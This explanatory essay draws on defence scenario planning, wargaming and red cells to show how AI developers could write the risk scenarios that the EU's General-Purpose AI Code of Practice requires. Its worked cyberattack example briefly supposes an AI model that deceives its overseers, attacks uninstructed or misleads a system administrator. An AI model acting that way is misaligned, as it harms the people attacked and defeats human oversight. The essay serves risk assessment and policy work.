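# Defence planning scenarios and wargaming as templates for AI risk scenarios

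## What the EU Code asks for and what defence planners already do

A defence planning scenario describes a possible war, including the adversary, the setting and the assumptions. A defence ministry approves the scenario for testing whether its planned forces would be adequate. Armed forces use these scenarios together with wargames, in which people play out a conflict by making decisions for each side, and red cells, which are groups that think and act as the enemy. They do this to find the faults in a plan or a purchase before a war exposes them.

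The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks specific to these models that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. One way to meet this requirement is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code). One step in the Code is to write scenarios of how each risk could come about, a task similar to what defence planners already do.

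The Code contains almost no instructions for writing risk scenarios. Measure 2.2, the rule on scenarios, is one sentence long in the final text, which is reproduced in *Code of Practice* by Zacherl (2025), a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it. Developers commit to writing "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified, in an appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary's definition of a systemic risk scenario is circular: "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A developer can't tell from these definitions whether three scenarios for biological weapons are enough or thirty are needed.

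The Code leaves scenarios open, so each developer decides alone what a sufficient set looks like. It does set numbers elsewhere. A developer must hand over at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test of a model. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests, and its glossary specifies a headcount and a budget for the outside hackers who might try to steal a model. There is a case for leaving scenarios open, since the recitals tie the level of documentation to the size of the risk, and a fixed number would suit some risks badly.

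### Who has to write scenarios

The Code is voluntary, but developers have the same legal duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. Developers who don't sign must prove compliance some other way.

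The scenario rule is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years if nobody raised it.

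In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Probably only a handful of the 21 build models that the safety chapter covers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter. Meta is not on the list. It announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported.

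### From a scenario to a decision to release

Four risks are compulsory for every developer under the chapter:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: a model could make it much easier to build or use such a weapon, or increase the damage. Accidents count as well as attacks.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives its overseers or replicates itself.
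- Cyber offence: a model could enable large and sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone could use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks from their models in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Each risk they identify needs its own scenarios.

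What happens to a scenario after that is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a developer writes one in which a dozen criminals use its model to find a flaw in software that many hospitals share, and then extort the hospitals. Measure 3.3 comes next, on risk modelling. This means specifying the pathways by which the harm could happen: the criminals find the flaw, write code to exploit it, get in, spread through the networks and demand money. The developer has to build this model on the scenarios from Measure 2.2 and use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary places beyond best practice. On paper, then, the method has to meet a stricter standard than the scenarios that go into it. (A recital narrows the difference, because it expects "appropriate" measures to require the state of the art in many cases too.)

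Under Measure 3.4, the developer then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, in any format it chooses. The examples in Zacherl's copy of the text range from a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. Two developers could therefore study the same hospital attack and submit results that nobody can compare.

Measure 4.1 covers how the developer decides whether risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer compares the model with these tiers and adds a safety margin for known weaknesses of the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or safeguards that attackers might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed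 until it has made the risk acceptable.

The link back to the scenarios is weakest here. Tiers must be based on capabilities, but they need not use risk estimates. A developer could therefore settle the question mostly on test scores, and the scenario about the hospitals would be only one of the things the decision must "take into account". But Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It is hard to see how anyone could argue that a test score is safe without some account of what an attacker would do with a model that scored higher.

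Finally, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Measure 7.3 requires the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. It does not list the scenarios by name. They arguably belong in the report anyway, because the developer must describe the results of risk identification, which include the scenarios, but a developer could read the Measure more narrowly and send a summary.

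If nobody writes the scenario about the hospitals, nobody models its pathway or estimates its probability, and the report to the AI Office omits that danger. Other provisions also depend on the scenarios. Testers must match the abilities of the attackers in them, and a developer can skip parts of the process for a new model if, among other conditions, it foresees no scenario materially different from those of an older, safe model. The Code's requirement for independent outside evaluators covers tests of the model but leaves the writing of scenarios to the developer.

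### The legal position in December 2026

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

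The Digital Omnibus, the main amendment to the Act, has not changed this. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it delays the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category separate from general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, notes that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

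The Office has begun to use those powers, so far by requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessment in response. Uuk (2026) summarises that request in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, along with an open letter from three civil-society groups. The groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

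Guidance on interpreting the Code has also started to appear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The Commission does not appear to have published anything comparable on Measure 2.2.

### Scenario, wargame and red cell

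Defence planners have had to work out for themselves what a scenario should contain and how to use it. Their three tools often appear together and people confuse them, so running one invented case through all three helps to distinguish them.

A defence planning scenario describes a fixed situation, so everyone who uses it starts from the same facts. For example, a hostile neighbour closes a strait to shipping in winter, with two weeks of warning, and the allies have not decided whether to help. Analysts can then check whether a planned fleet has enough minesweepers for that strait in those two weeks. The people in the scenario make only the choices written into it.

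A wargame adds players' choices to a scenario. One team plays the home side, called Blue, and another plays the adversary, called Red. For example, Blue might send a convoy with an escort, while Red, expecting this, has laid mines at the far end of the route. A control group decides what happens as a result, which is called adjudication, and tells the teams, who then move again from the new position. The game produces a record of what particular people decided under pressure and how their opponents responded, and a second group of players might well produce a different one.

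The red cell plays the opponent, Red, in the game, and its members are supposed to play to win. A red cell can also work without a game, by reading Blue's plan and challenging its assumptions. It might ask why Blue would get two weeks of warning, or why the neighbour would close the strait when it could simply threaten to. A sponsor can also run a game without a real red cell by having the control group move the enemy's forces according to a script, but then Blue faces only the enemy that the scriptwriter imagined.

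A computer simulation differs from a wargame because nobody makes decisions while it runs. People set the starting values and rules, and the program calculates the outcome. It can repeat the same battle thousands of times with small changes, which no group of players could do. A wargame's control group may also use a simulation to calculate losses. In a live exercise, real units move real equipment. This can show whether crews are able to carry out a procedure, but cost and safety rules limit what they may try, so a navy cannot destroy half its fleet to study the effects.

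AI developers are most likely to be confused by the term "red-teaming". In AI companies, it means attacking the model, for example by trying to write prompts that get past its safeguards. The Code lists red-teaming as an example of model evaluation, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people at a task. Such work can establish that a model will give a criminal usable attack code. A military red cell would start from that code and ask what the criminals would do with it, which hospital they would pick, and how they would react once the hospital's staff noticed. A company can have a large, skilled red team and still have nobody working out what an adversary would do.

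Planners standardise their scenarios mainly because proposals compete for the same money. An air force that wants bombers can always describe a war that bombers would win, and an army can do the same for artillery. If both have to show how their proposals would perform in the same war, the ministry can compare them. For this purpose, the scenario has to be plausible enough for a meaningful comparison, but it does not have to be an accurate forecast.

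The EU system has no such yardstick yet. For biological risks, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds evaluations hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that developers have partly set for themselves. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, to make those choices visible without dictating them. A defence ministry goes further by writing the scenario itself and requiring the services to use it.

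Through its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender for technical assistance, the European Commission is paying contractors to hold workshops with the AI Office on each of the four compulsory risks and on a fifth group, "sociotechnical" risks. The workshops are to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds for each. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the research organisation FAR.AI leads the work on CBRN weapons and will supply threat models, as well as benchmarks for the scenarios. The scenarios are meant to guide the Office's evaluations of models, and the Code does not oblige developers to adopt them.

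## Choosing how many scenarios to write and which ones

Defence planners have three main ways to choose a set of scenarios. They can name a few wars and plan for those. They can name many wars and test the planned forces under a wide range of conditions for each. Or they can sort every threat they can think of into classes, then write cases for each class.

### A few named wars

The best-known set of defence planning scenarios contains only two wars. In 1993 Les Aspin, the US defense secretary, published the Bottom-Up Review, a study of the forces the country needed after the Cold War. It required US forces to be able to fight two major regional conflicts at nearly the same time. In practice, these were an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of South Korea. Both were large cross-border ground invasions, and the think tank CSBA compares them to the 1991 Gulf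 War.

US planners wanted to plan for two wars at once because an enemy in one region might attack while US forces were busy in another. Many strategists consider the ability to win both essential, according to *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND. But political leaders have repeatedly weakened the standard. The think tank CNAS (2020) treats which scenarios could happen together as a separate decision for planners. AI developers have the same problem, because two groups might misuse a model in the same week, and a team that could handle either incident might be unable to handle both. A set of scenarios that each contain only one incident would not test for this.

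The two-war standard was a new version of an older method. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), Paul Davis of RAND describes how the Pentagon had planned since the 1960s against a "bounding threat", preparing for the largest enemy and assuming that the same forces would cope with anything smaller. Davis calls this a trick, but says it worked reasonably well for many years. The Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces built to fight it were varied. Iraq and North Korea were much smaller threats, and planners in the 1990s assumed both would be larger than seemed likely.

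Naming the enemy has advantages. Mazarr and colleagues point out that a planner preparing for North Korea can study its special forces and work out that South Korea will need guards for its ports and surveillance along its coast. A named enemy also makes a budget easier to explain to the people who pay for it. General Colin Powell had suggested planning for two generic wars, "East" and "West", but Aspin rejected the idea as too abstract. An AI developer gains in the same way from writing about criminals who extort hospitals, because a scenario in which "a malicious actor disrupts essential services" gives testers very little to work with.

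A scenario that is hard in one respect tends to be easy in another. A huge invading army takes time to assemble, so the defender gets a warning. A familiar region may have bases that are already stocked. Davis disputes the common belief that the Pentagon planned for the worst case, because its scenarios tested some abilities severely but rested on very optimistic assumptions about others. The same could easily happen with AI. A scenario in which a hostile state steals a model reveals little about how much the model would help an amateur, because state hackers are already skilled, even though it looks like the worst case for cyberattack.

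In 1997 the National Defense Panel, a group of outside experts set up under an act of Congress, criticized the two-war standard. According to *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the panel concluded that the Pentagon had focused its resources on an unlikely event, two big wars at once. GAO had also found that the Pentagon's 1997 review looked at too few alternatives to the existing force.

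### Many conditions instead of a few wars

The Pentagon officially switched to "capabilities-based planning" in the Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, a study that Congress then required every four years. Davis defines the method as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices.

Davis thinks it is misleading to contrast this with "threat-based" planning, as people often do, because nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year (the US defence budget at the time) on insurance against no threat in particular. He objects to relying on one or two "point scenarios", each with a fixed enemy, warning time and course of events. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also identifies this reliance as what had gone wrong.

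Davis recommends two steps. The first is to write a long list of "name-level" scenarios, which are little more than titles. His own list has 15, ranging from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. He thinks such a list is useful mainly for broadening the imagination.

The second step is to take each important name and list everything about it that could vary. Davis calls the result a "scenario space", and he sorts the variables into six categories:

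- the political and military context, such as who is allied with whom and how much warning there is
- each side's objectives and strategies
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces actually fight, given their training and morale
- the environment, including terrain and weather
- any other assumptions in the model, such as how fast an army moves

The definition of success could be a seventh, since stopping an invasion early requires different forces from stopping it eventually. Each detailed scenario is one point in this space, and analysts test the planned forces at many points.

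Davis gives the example of a defender who aims to stop an invading army within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defender has 1 to 2.5 days. Unless something slows the invader down, command posts, reconnaissance and aircraft must be working almost as soon as the war starts. The planner learns how quickly the defence must be ready without deciding who the invader is. Davis concludes that a scenario's name often matters much less than its details.

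For a developer, "criminals extort hospitals" only names a scenario. The danger might depend far more on whether the attackers have bypassed the model's safeguards, or on how quickly hospitals install security updates, than on the attackers being criminals.

Capabilities-based planning has its own weaknesses, and Mazarr and colleagues list several. Planners struggle to think usefully about a war without knowing whom they would be fighting and over what. An institution can call almost anything it already owns a useful capability. The work can also become overwhelming.

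*Alternative Futures and Army Force Planning* (Nichiporuk, 2005) kept the work manageable by combining trends in five areas, including technology and demographics, into just six future worlds for the US Army. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used robust decision making to study which mix of munitions to buy. This method tests a plan against a wide range of plausible futures, identifies the conditions in which it fails, and uses those conditions as the scenarios. Planners usually choose scenarios before testing a plan, but here the scenarios come from the tests, so nobody has to guess in advance which ones will be interesting. The method needs a model of the problem that can run many times, and nobody has a good one for most AI risks.

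### Sorting threats into classes

Norway's defence research institute, FFI, starts from the whole range of threats and narrows it down using morphological analysis, a method the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed for problems that are hard to solve by calculation. Iver Johansen of FFI explains each step in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018), using scenarios that he and a small group of experts first made for the Norwegian chief of defence in 2006.

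The group began by asking what security challenges Norway could face from outside. They broke this question into four variables and listed four kinds of actor (a state, a network, a business and individuals), four goals, eight methods and six kinds of means, which gives 768 combinations.

To avoid reviewing all 768 combinations, the group checked the 176 pairs of values. It rejected a pair if the two values were contradictory by definition, or if it was impossible or highly improbable for them to occur together in practice. It then removed every combination that contained a rejected pair, which left 12. Finally, the group merged combinations whose differences had no practical use, which produced six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations.

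Planners use scenario classes to identify what kinds of task the armed forces must be able to do. To work out how many ships or soldiers a task takes, planners write cases within a class, with specific routes and timetables.

The choice of scenarios depends heavily on individual judgements. The group ruled out the conquest of all of Norway because only Russia could conceivably attempt it, and they considered it beyond Russia's capacity for the foreseeable future. They also removed regime change as a goal, which had appeared in 192 of the 768 combinations, because they took it to require full conquest. If they were wrong about Russia, the method would have excluded the most serious threat. Johansen recommends testing how the result changes when the judgements change.

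He returned to the danger in *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging* (2022), FFI's third revision of the set. His example of a wrongly dismissed possibility is the German attack through the Ardennes in May 1940, which planners had ruled out because they thought the terrain unsuitable or impossible for mechanised forces.

That revision used fewer combinations (324), but 32 of them remained, forming nine classes. The additions included unconventional warfare, influence operations and economic pressure. FFI wanted to capture conflicts that fall between war and peace, which the old classes had not described well.

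Johansen admits that the method takes time, relies on judgement throughout and cannot prove that the list of variables is complete. But the method leaves a record that outsiders can follow, so a critic who disagrees about Russia can find the exact pair in the table and dispute it. This is also its main attraction for AI developers, who have to justify their choices to a regulator that took no part in them.

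### Too few scenarios, or too many

There is fairly strong evidence that planners choose too few scenarios. Mazarr and colleagues interviewed current and former planners and drew on RAND's *Force Planning Scenarios, 1945–2016*, a history of the scenarios behind US ground forces. They found no clear or objective criteria for narrowing dozens of possible scenarios to a handful. Senior leaders chose the ones they found plausible and representative, which sometimes meant accepting the conventional wisdom. Before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, many experts thought a ground war between major powers deeply implausible, and the Pentagon shifted its analysis and money towards air and sea forces. Planners then had to respond in a hurry when Russia appeared to threaten the Baltic states.

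Davis's 2002 list included "Russia threatens or invades the Baltic states". Listing the scenario did not help, because the Pentagon had not worked through what such a war would require.

RAND's *Better Defense Planning Could Use Statistics to Try to See into the Future* (2022) describes a similar case from February 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine when the US was about to publish a defence strategy that put China first, and the US sent tens of thousands more troops to Europe. Planners in other countries have also predicted badly. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Great Power War* looked at ten great-power wars since 1815 and found that politicians and planners had wrongly predicted critical aspects of every one.

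Planners usually say that their scenarios are only examples, but this has never worked for long because people want something concrete. Davis and a colleague wrote in 1993 that, after a while, the "test cases" become "the" cases. Outsiders also read meaning into the choice of scenarios, as the Pentagon discovered when a set of its scenarios leaked in 1992.

Adding scenarios does not necessarily help. According to CSBA, each of the four defence reviews after 1993 kept the two regional wars and added other types and combinations of scenarios. The armed services could then use the longer list to justify what they already planned to buy.

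Planners also have good reason to limit breadth. A force that must do well in every future costs more, and some of the money goes to far-fetched threats. Priorities are harder to set because each future requires different equipment. Decision-makers can also keep only so many scenarios in mind, so a standard textbook on scenarios, cited by Johansen, recommends two, three or at most four. Johansen himself prefers to cover the full range with classes of scenarios.

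Mazarr and colleagues propose a two-tier system in which a small team constantly produces rough scenarios and only a few of these get the full, expensive analysis. Senior leaders would also pick three or four that deserve attention as future risks, even though the size of the force does not yet depend on them. Mazarr and colleagues add that the Pentagon may need more versions of its existing scenarios, with different assumptions, more than it needs new scenarios.

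This seems the best answer available, and it should suit AI developers well because a rough scenario is only a paragraph or two of text, though they should probably not expect too much from it. Fitzsimmons argues in *Scenario Planning And Strategy In The Pentagon* that scenarios have helped most with developing particular capabilities and programmes, and have fallen short in shaping strategy and the overall force. If the same holds for AI, scenarios will be more useful for deciding what to test and which safeguards to build than for deciding whether to release a model.

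### An illustrative set for AI-enabled cyberattack

The following table illustrates the Norwegian method by applying it to cyberattack. A real developer would want to debate every line.

| Variable | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Actor | state hacking unit; criminal group; lone amateur; the model itself, acting uninstructed |
| Model access | ordinary account; account with safeguards bypassed; stolen copy of the model |
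| Target | hospitals; electricity grid; payment system; supplier of widely used software |
| Autonomy | advice only; a person approves each step; the model runs the attack alone |
| Defender readiness | low; average; high |

(When the model is the actor, "access" means the setting in which it was running when it started the attack.)

There are 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. One pair, an uninstructed model that only gives advice, looks inconsistent because a person has to carry out the advice and is then the attacker. Removing it eliminates 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations and leaves 396. An uninstructed model that needs a person's approval for every step can stay, because people do approve things without reading them.

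The Norwegian group eliminated 98 percent of their combinations by checking them for consistency, but here the same check eliminates only 8 percent, because almost any attacker can use a model against almost any target. The developer therefore has to choose among the remaining combinations on other grounds.

The pair of a lone amateur and a stolen model should stay in, even though striking it would remove another 36 combinations. An amateur is unlikely to steal a model at present, but somebody else could steal one and publish it, and then any amateur could get a copy.

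The smallest set that includes every value at least once has four scenarios, because the longest lists have four values. This is one such set:

| Actor | Model access | Target | Autonomy | Defender readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone amateur | safeguards bypassed | hospitals | advice only | low |
| Criminal group | ordinary account | payment system | a person approves each step | average |
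| State hacking unit | stolen copy | electricity grid | the model runs the attack alone | high |
| Uninstructed model | ordinary account | supplier of widely used software | the model runs the attack alone | low |

A developer could truthfully say that this set covers every actor, target and level of autonomy, but it includes only 40 of the 114 pairs of values that remain possible. It has no criminals attacking hospitals, for example, which is one of the most obvious scenarios. The set also makes causes hard to separate. If the attack on the hospitals turns out to be the most dangerous, the reason might be the bypassed safeguards or the hospitals' poor defences, and no other scenario in the set would help to show which.

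Covering every pair of actor and target takes at least 16 scenarios, since there are 4 × 4 pairs and each scenario contains one. Filling in the other columns carefully can make the same 16 include all 114 possible pairs of values. But they are only 4 percent of the 396 combinations, and may well miss a dangerous mixture of three or more values.

Sixteen detailed scenarios would be a lot of work for one risk out of four or more. A sensible compromise is to write all 16 as short sketches and develop only some of them in full. The developer could compare the sketches by the tests and safeguards each would require. For example, monitoring customers' accounts might catch the criminals but is useless against a state that runs a stolen copy on its own computers, so both sketches deserve full treatment. If two sketches require the same tests and safeguards, only one of them needs a detailed version.

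It is also worth keeping at least one scenario that seems unlikely but would do enormous damage. Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* argues for this in planning against China, and mentions a RAND series of unconventional scenarios set as far away as the space between the Earth and the Moon.

On this basis, the developer might write five scenarios in full, one for each of the four pairings of actor and target in the table and one for the criminals who extort hospitals. It could then vary the access and the defenders' readiness in each, as Davis would, instead of inventing more stories.

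The developer should also write down what it left out. Defence ministries have often failed to do this. Mazarr and colleagues found that once the Pentagon settles on one way of fighting a scenario, no usable record remains of the alternatives, and GAO complained that the 2001 review told Congress little about the assumptions in its analysis. Part of such a record might look like this:

| Left out | Reason | What would bring it back |
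| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninstructed model, advice only (36 combinations) | Whoever acts on the advice is the attacker | Evidence that a model can steer users into an attack without their noticing |
| Lone amateur against the electricity grid (27 combinations, sketched only) | Same tests and safeguards as the state attack on the grid | Tests in which amateurs get much further than expected |
| Water supply as a target (never among the values) | Assumed to be similar to the electricity grid | Advice from water companies that their systems fail differently |

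Each row should also have a name and a date, so that a reviewer knows whom to ask. The reasons matter because they let a reviewer challenge a decision. For the first row, a reviewer might reasonably say that the developer should never have struck the pair, because a model could deliberately mislead a system administrator while only giving advice.

### What a reviewer should ask about "appropriate"

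The number of scenarios alone can't settle whether a set is "appropriate", which in the Code means suitable and necessary. Four scenarios might be adequate if the developer considered 396 combinations and can explain its choice, and thirty might be inadequate if they are all about criminals with ordinary accounts. A reviewer would learn more from these questions:

- What were the variables and values, and who outside the company had a chance to add to them?
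- Which combinations did the developer strike out, and was each one impossible or only unlikely?
- Is there a comforting assumption that all the scenarios share? If the safeguards work in every one, or the defenders are always alert, the set has the same flaw as the Pentagon's supposed worst cases.
- Which test, safeguard or decision would have been different without this scenario? If the answer is none, it may not be "necessary" in the Code's sense.
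- Which scenario came closest to being included, and why did the developer drop it? People who have really made a choice can usually answer this at once.

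## Writing a scenario at the right level of detail and keeping it current

After choosing its scenarios, a developer has to decide how much to write about each one. From 2002, the Pentagon used a system that described each threat at three levels of detail. The most detailed level took so long to write that the system broke down.

### Three documents for each threat

The Pentagon called the system Support for Strategic Analysis. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) describes how it worked and why it failed. Officials told the auditors that it began because Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, had no objective way to compare the armed services' proposals. Each service had worked from its own assumptions during the 1990s.

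The new system was supposed to give everyone the same starting point. For each threat, three offices each led the work on one document:

| Document | Lead author | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Planning Scenario | The Pentagon's civilian policy office | The threat, the adversary's capabilities, the strategic objectives, the broad approach to meeting the threat, and the assumptions |
| Concept of Operations | The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US military officers | How US forces would meet the threat, and with which major forces, such as ships and fighter squadrons |
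| Detailed View | Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), the office that checks the services' budgets | The numbers and types of units needed to carry out the concept |

In the invented case of the hostile neighbour that closes a strait in winter, the first document would describe the neighbour, its mines and the two weeks of warning, and set the objective of reopening the strait. The second would propose escorted convoys with minesweepers ahead of them. The third would give the number of minesweepers needed, along with the supply ships and repair crews to keep them running.

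The services helped write all three documents and were also their main users. They ran them through campaign models (computer simulations of a whole war) and used the results to support their budget requests.

GAO does not state a reason for separating the threat from the response, but the system's purpose suggests one. Pentagon guidance described the documents as a common starting point for exploring different ways to meet a threat, and warned that the forces in them were not requirements. If one document contains both the threat and the response, anyone trying a different response has to rewrite the document and may change the threat in the process. The separation was never complete, because the top document included a broad approach to meeting the threat.

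### How detail defeated the system

Officials told GAO that building and approving the Detailed View for a single threat took one to two years. The services wanted enough detail to run their simulations, and the offices involved wanted everyone to agree. The Pentagon objected to the word "consensus" because its rules required only coordination, but its own 2016 guidance had listed the "degree of consensus" as something to reform. The finished product was also hard to vary, which was a serious fault because it was meant to be a starting point.

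CAPE stopped building Detailed Views in 2012. The services still wanted the information for their simulations, so some of it moved up into the Concepts of Operations, which also became slow to write. The Joint Staff stopped producing Concepts of Operations in 2015, and in March 2018 it retired all the existing ones because they were outdated or did not fit the new National Defense Strategy. By September 2018, no Detailed View was available for any threat.

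The top layer also went out of date, even though it was the shortest. The policy office did not update its scenarios between May 2017 and January 2018, while it worked on the new strategy. In August 2018 it issued short updates to three of them, with only the minimum of assumptions. By then, all four services had finished the analysis for their next budget request.

Meanwhile the services had been editing the old Concepts of Operations themselves, for instance to add newer intelligence about an adversary's weapons. Each edit was probably an improvement, but two services that cited the same scenario might no longer be analysing the same war. The Pentagon had built the system to compare the services' analyses, and it could no longer rely on those comparisons. An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Its testers, its security staff and the people who write its Model Report all have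 good reasons to adjust a scenario, and nothing stops each group from keeping its own copy.

Writing the documents also left little time to use them. According to the 2016 guidance, effort went into developing the starting points rather than analysing them. The services seldom varied their assumptions unless a senior leader told them to, and some officials said the services had also used their role to get favoured forces written in. All four tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although they were reporting readiness problems that would take four years or more to fix. When the Air Force did vary an assumption, the rate at which it bought F-35 fighters, it found that it could reduce risk by holding the rate steady and spending the savings on munitions.

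In its reply to GAO, the Pentagon asked the auditors to acknowledge that the system had suffered from "poor implementation" and was not fundamentally unsound. This is partly fair. All four services said they still needed the top two documents and kept using them even though they were outdated, so a shared description of the threat was clearly worth having. But bad management can't be the whole explanation, because when CAPE stopped writing the detail, it reappeared one layer up. The pressure for detail came from the users, and better managers would have faced it too.

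Chris Dougherty, a former official who helped write the 2018 strategy and spent two and a half years trying to revive the system, was harsher. *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process* (Bertuca, 2019) quotes him as saying, "I never saw this process function."

### What replaced it

At first the Pentagon replaced the system with faster and looser work. Adam Winkleman of CAPE told Bertuca that the old process had taken a couple of years to produce a single answer. Analysts now developed several concepts at once, he said, and did in a month what used to take years. John Pendleton, who had signed the audit, accepted the need for speed but warned that the new process would not survive a change of leadership unless it was institutionalised.

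In April 2021 the Pentagon set up an Analysis Working Group, and in February 2022 it adopted the group's standards in a memorandum. Anyone who analyses a joint campaign must now run at least one case from a common starting point, which includes the approved Defense Planning Scenarios and shared data on the adversary's capabilities and intent. Analysts are also expected to run cases that depart from this starting point. They must present several options and highlight their key assumptions.

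GAO now counts all three of its recommendations as implemented. The latest step it lists is the 2022 memorandum, which GAO notes does not explicitly require anyone to keep the products up to date.

The rule about running one common case seems the most useful part for AI developers, because people will edit scenarios regardless of the rules. A testing team could make the hospitals' defences as strong or weak as it liked, as long as it also reported the result for the standard version.

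### One cyber scenario at three levels

Suppose that in late April 2026 a developer wrote up the scenario in which criminals extort hospitals. It could describe the threat in the first level, describe the course of the attack and the safeguards in the second, and specify one test in the third. These details are invented.

| Field | Level 1: the threat | Level 2: the attack and the response | Level 3: one test |
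| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | A dozen criminals who have extorted companies before but can't find new software flaws themselves | Two of them operate the model; the rest handle negotiation and payment | A tester with about the same skills as the two operators |
| Access | Customer accounts with the safeguards bypassed | Ten accounts under false names, so that no single one looks unusually busy | The model with its safeguards switched off, standard hacking tools and a fixed budget for each run |
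| Steps | Break in through software that many hospitals share, lock the patient records, demand money | (1) Find a flaw; (2) write code that exploits it; (3) enter a hospital's network; (4) take control of the network; (5) lock the records and demand money | Step 4 only, on a small, weakly secured simulated network, in ten runs |
| Safeguards | Left blank | Refusals at steps 1 and 2; account monitoring at steps 1 to 4 | None, to measure what happens if they fail |
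| Assumptions | Hospitals are slow to install security updates | On a well-secured network, a person has to guide the model through step 4 | The simulated network resembles a typical hospital's; nobody defends it during the run |
| Harm | Hospitals turn emergency patients away for days | Twenty hospitals lose access to their records for five days | Not measured; the test records how far the model gets and what it costs |
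| Obsolete if | Criminals can download an equally capable model, so that accounts no longer matter | A model takes over a well-secured network without help | A model completes more than half of the runs, so that the test is too easy |

Level 1 is short enough for a hospital manager to read and correct. It omits the safeguards for the same reason the Pentagon tried to keep the response separate. If the threat description said that the company's monitoring catches the criminals, nobody could use the description to find out how much depends on the monitoring.

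Most of the arguments inside the company will probably be about level 2, because it ties each safeguard to a step and so makes gaps easy to see. In this example, no safeguard applies to step 5, and all the safeguards on earlier steps depend on the company recognising the criminals' accounts. The developer can estimate the likelihood of each step later, when it turns the scenario into a risk estimate.

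Level 3 covers only one of the five steps, whereas a Detailed View had to cover the whole force. A developer should write this level only when somebody is about to run a test, and only for the part under test. Steps 1 and 2 should each have their own level 3, because the model would help these criminals most with finding flaws and writing code. Step 5 involves the model so little that it may never need one.

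To decide whether a detail belongs in the scenario, the developer can ask whether changing it would change a test, a safeguard or a decision. The scenario can leave out which city the hospitals are in, because that would change none of these. It has to include whether someone watches the hospital's network at night, which could change all three. If nobody knows the answer, the scenario can give one and mark it as an assumption.

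People are most likely to fill in the bottom row badly. A condition such as "If AI capabilities improve significantly" is useless because no particular event would settle whether it had happened. A good condition names something that a particular person can look up. A developer could also copy many of these conditions into its Model Report, where it has to state when the case for accepting the risk would fail.

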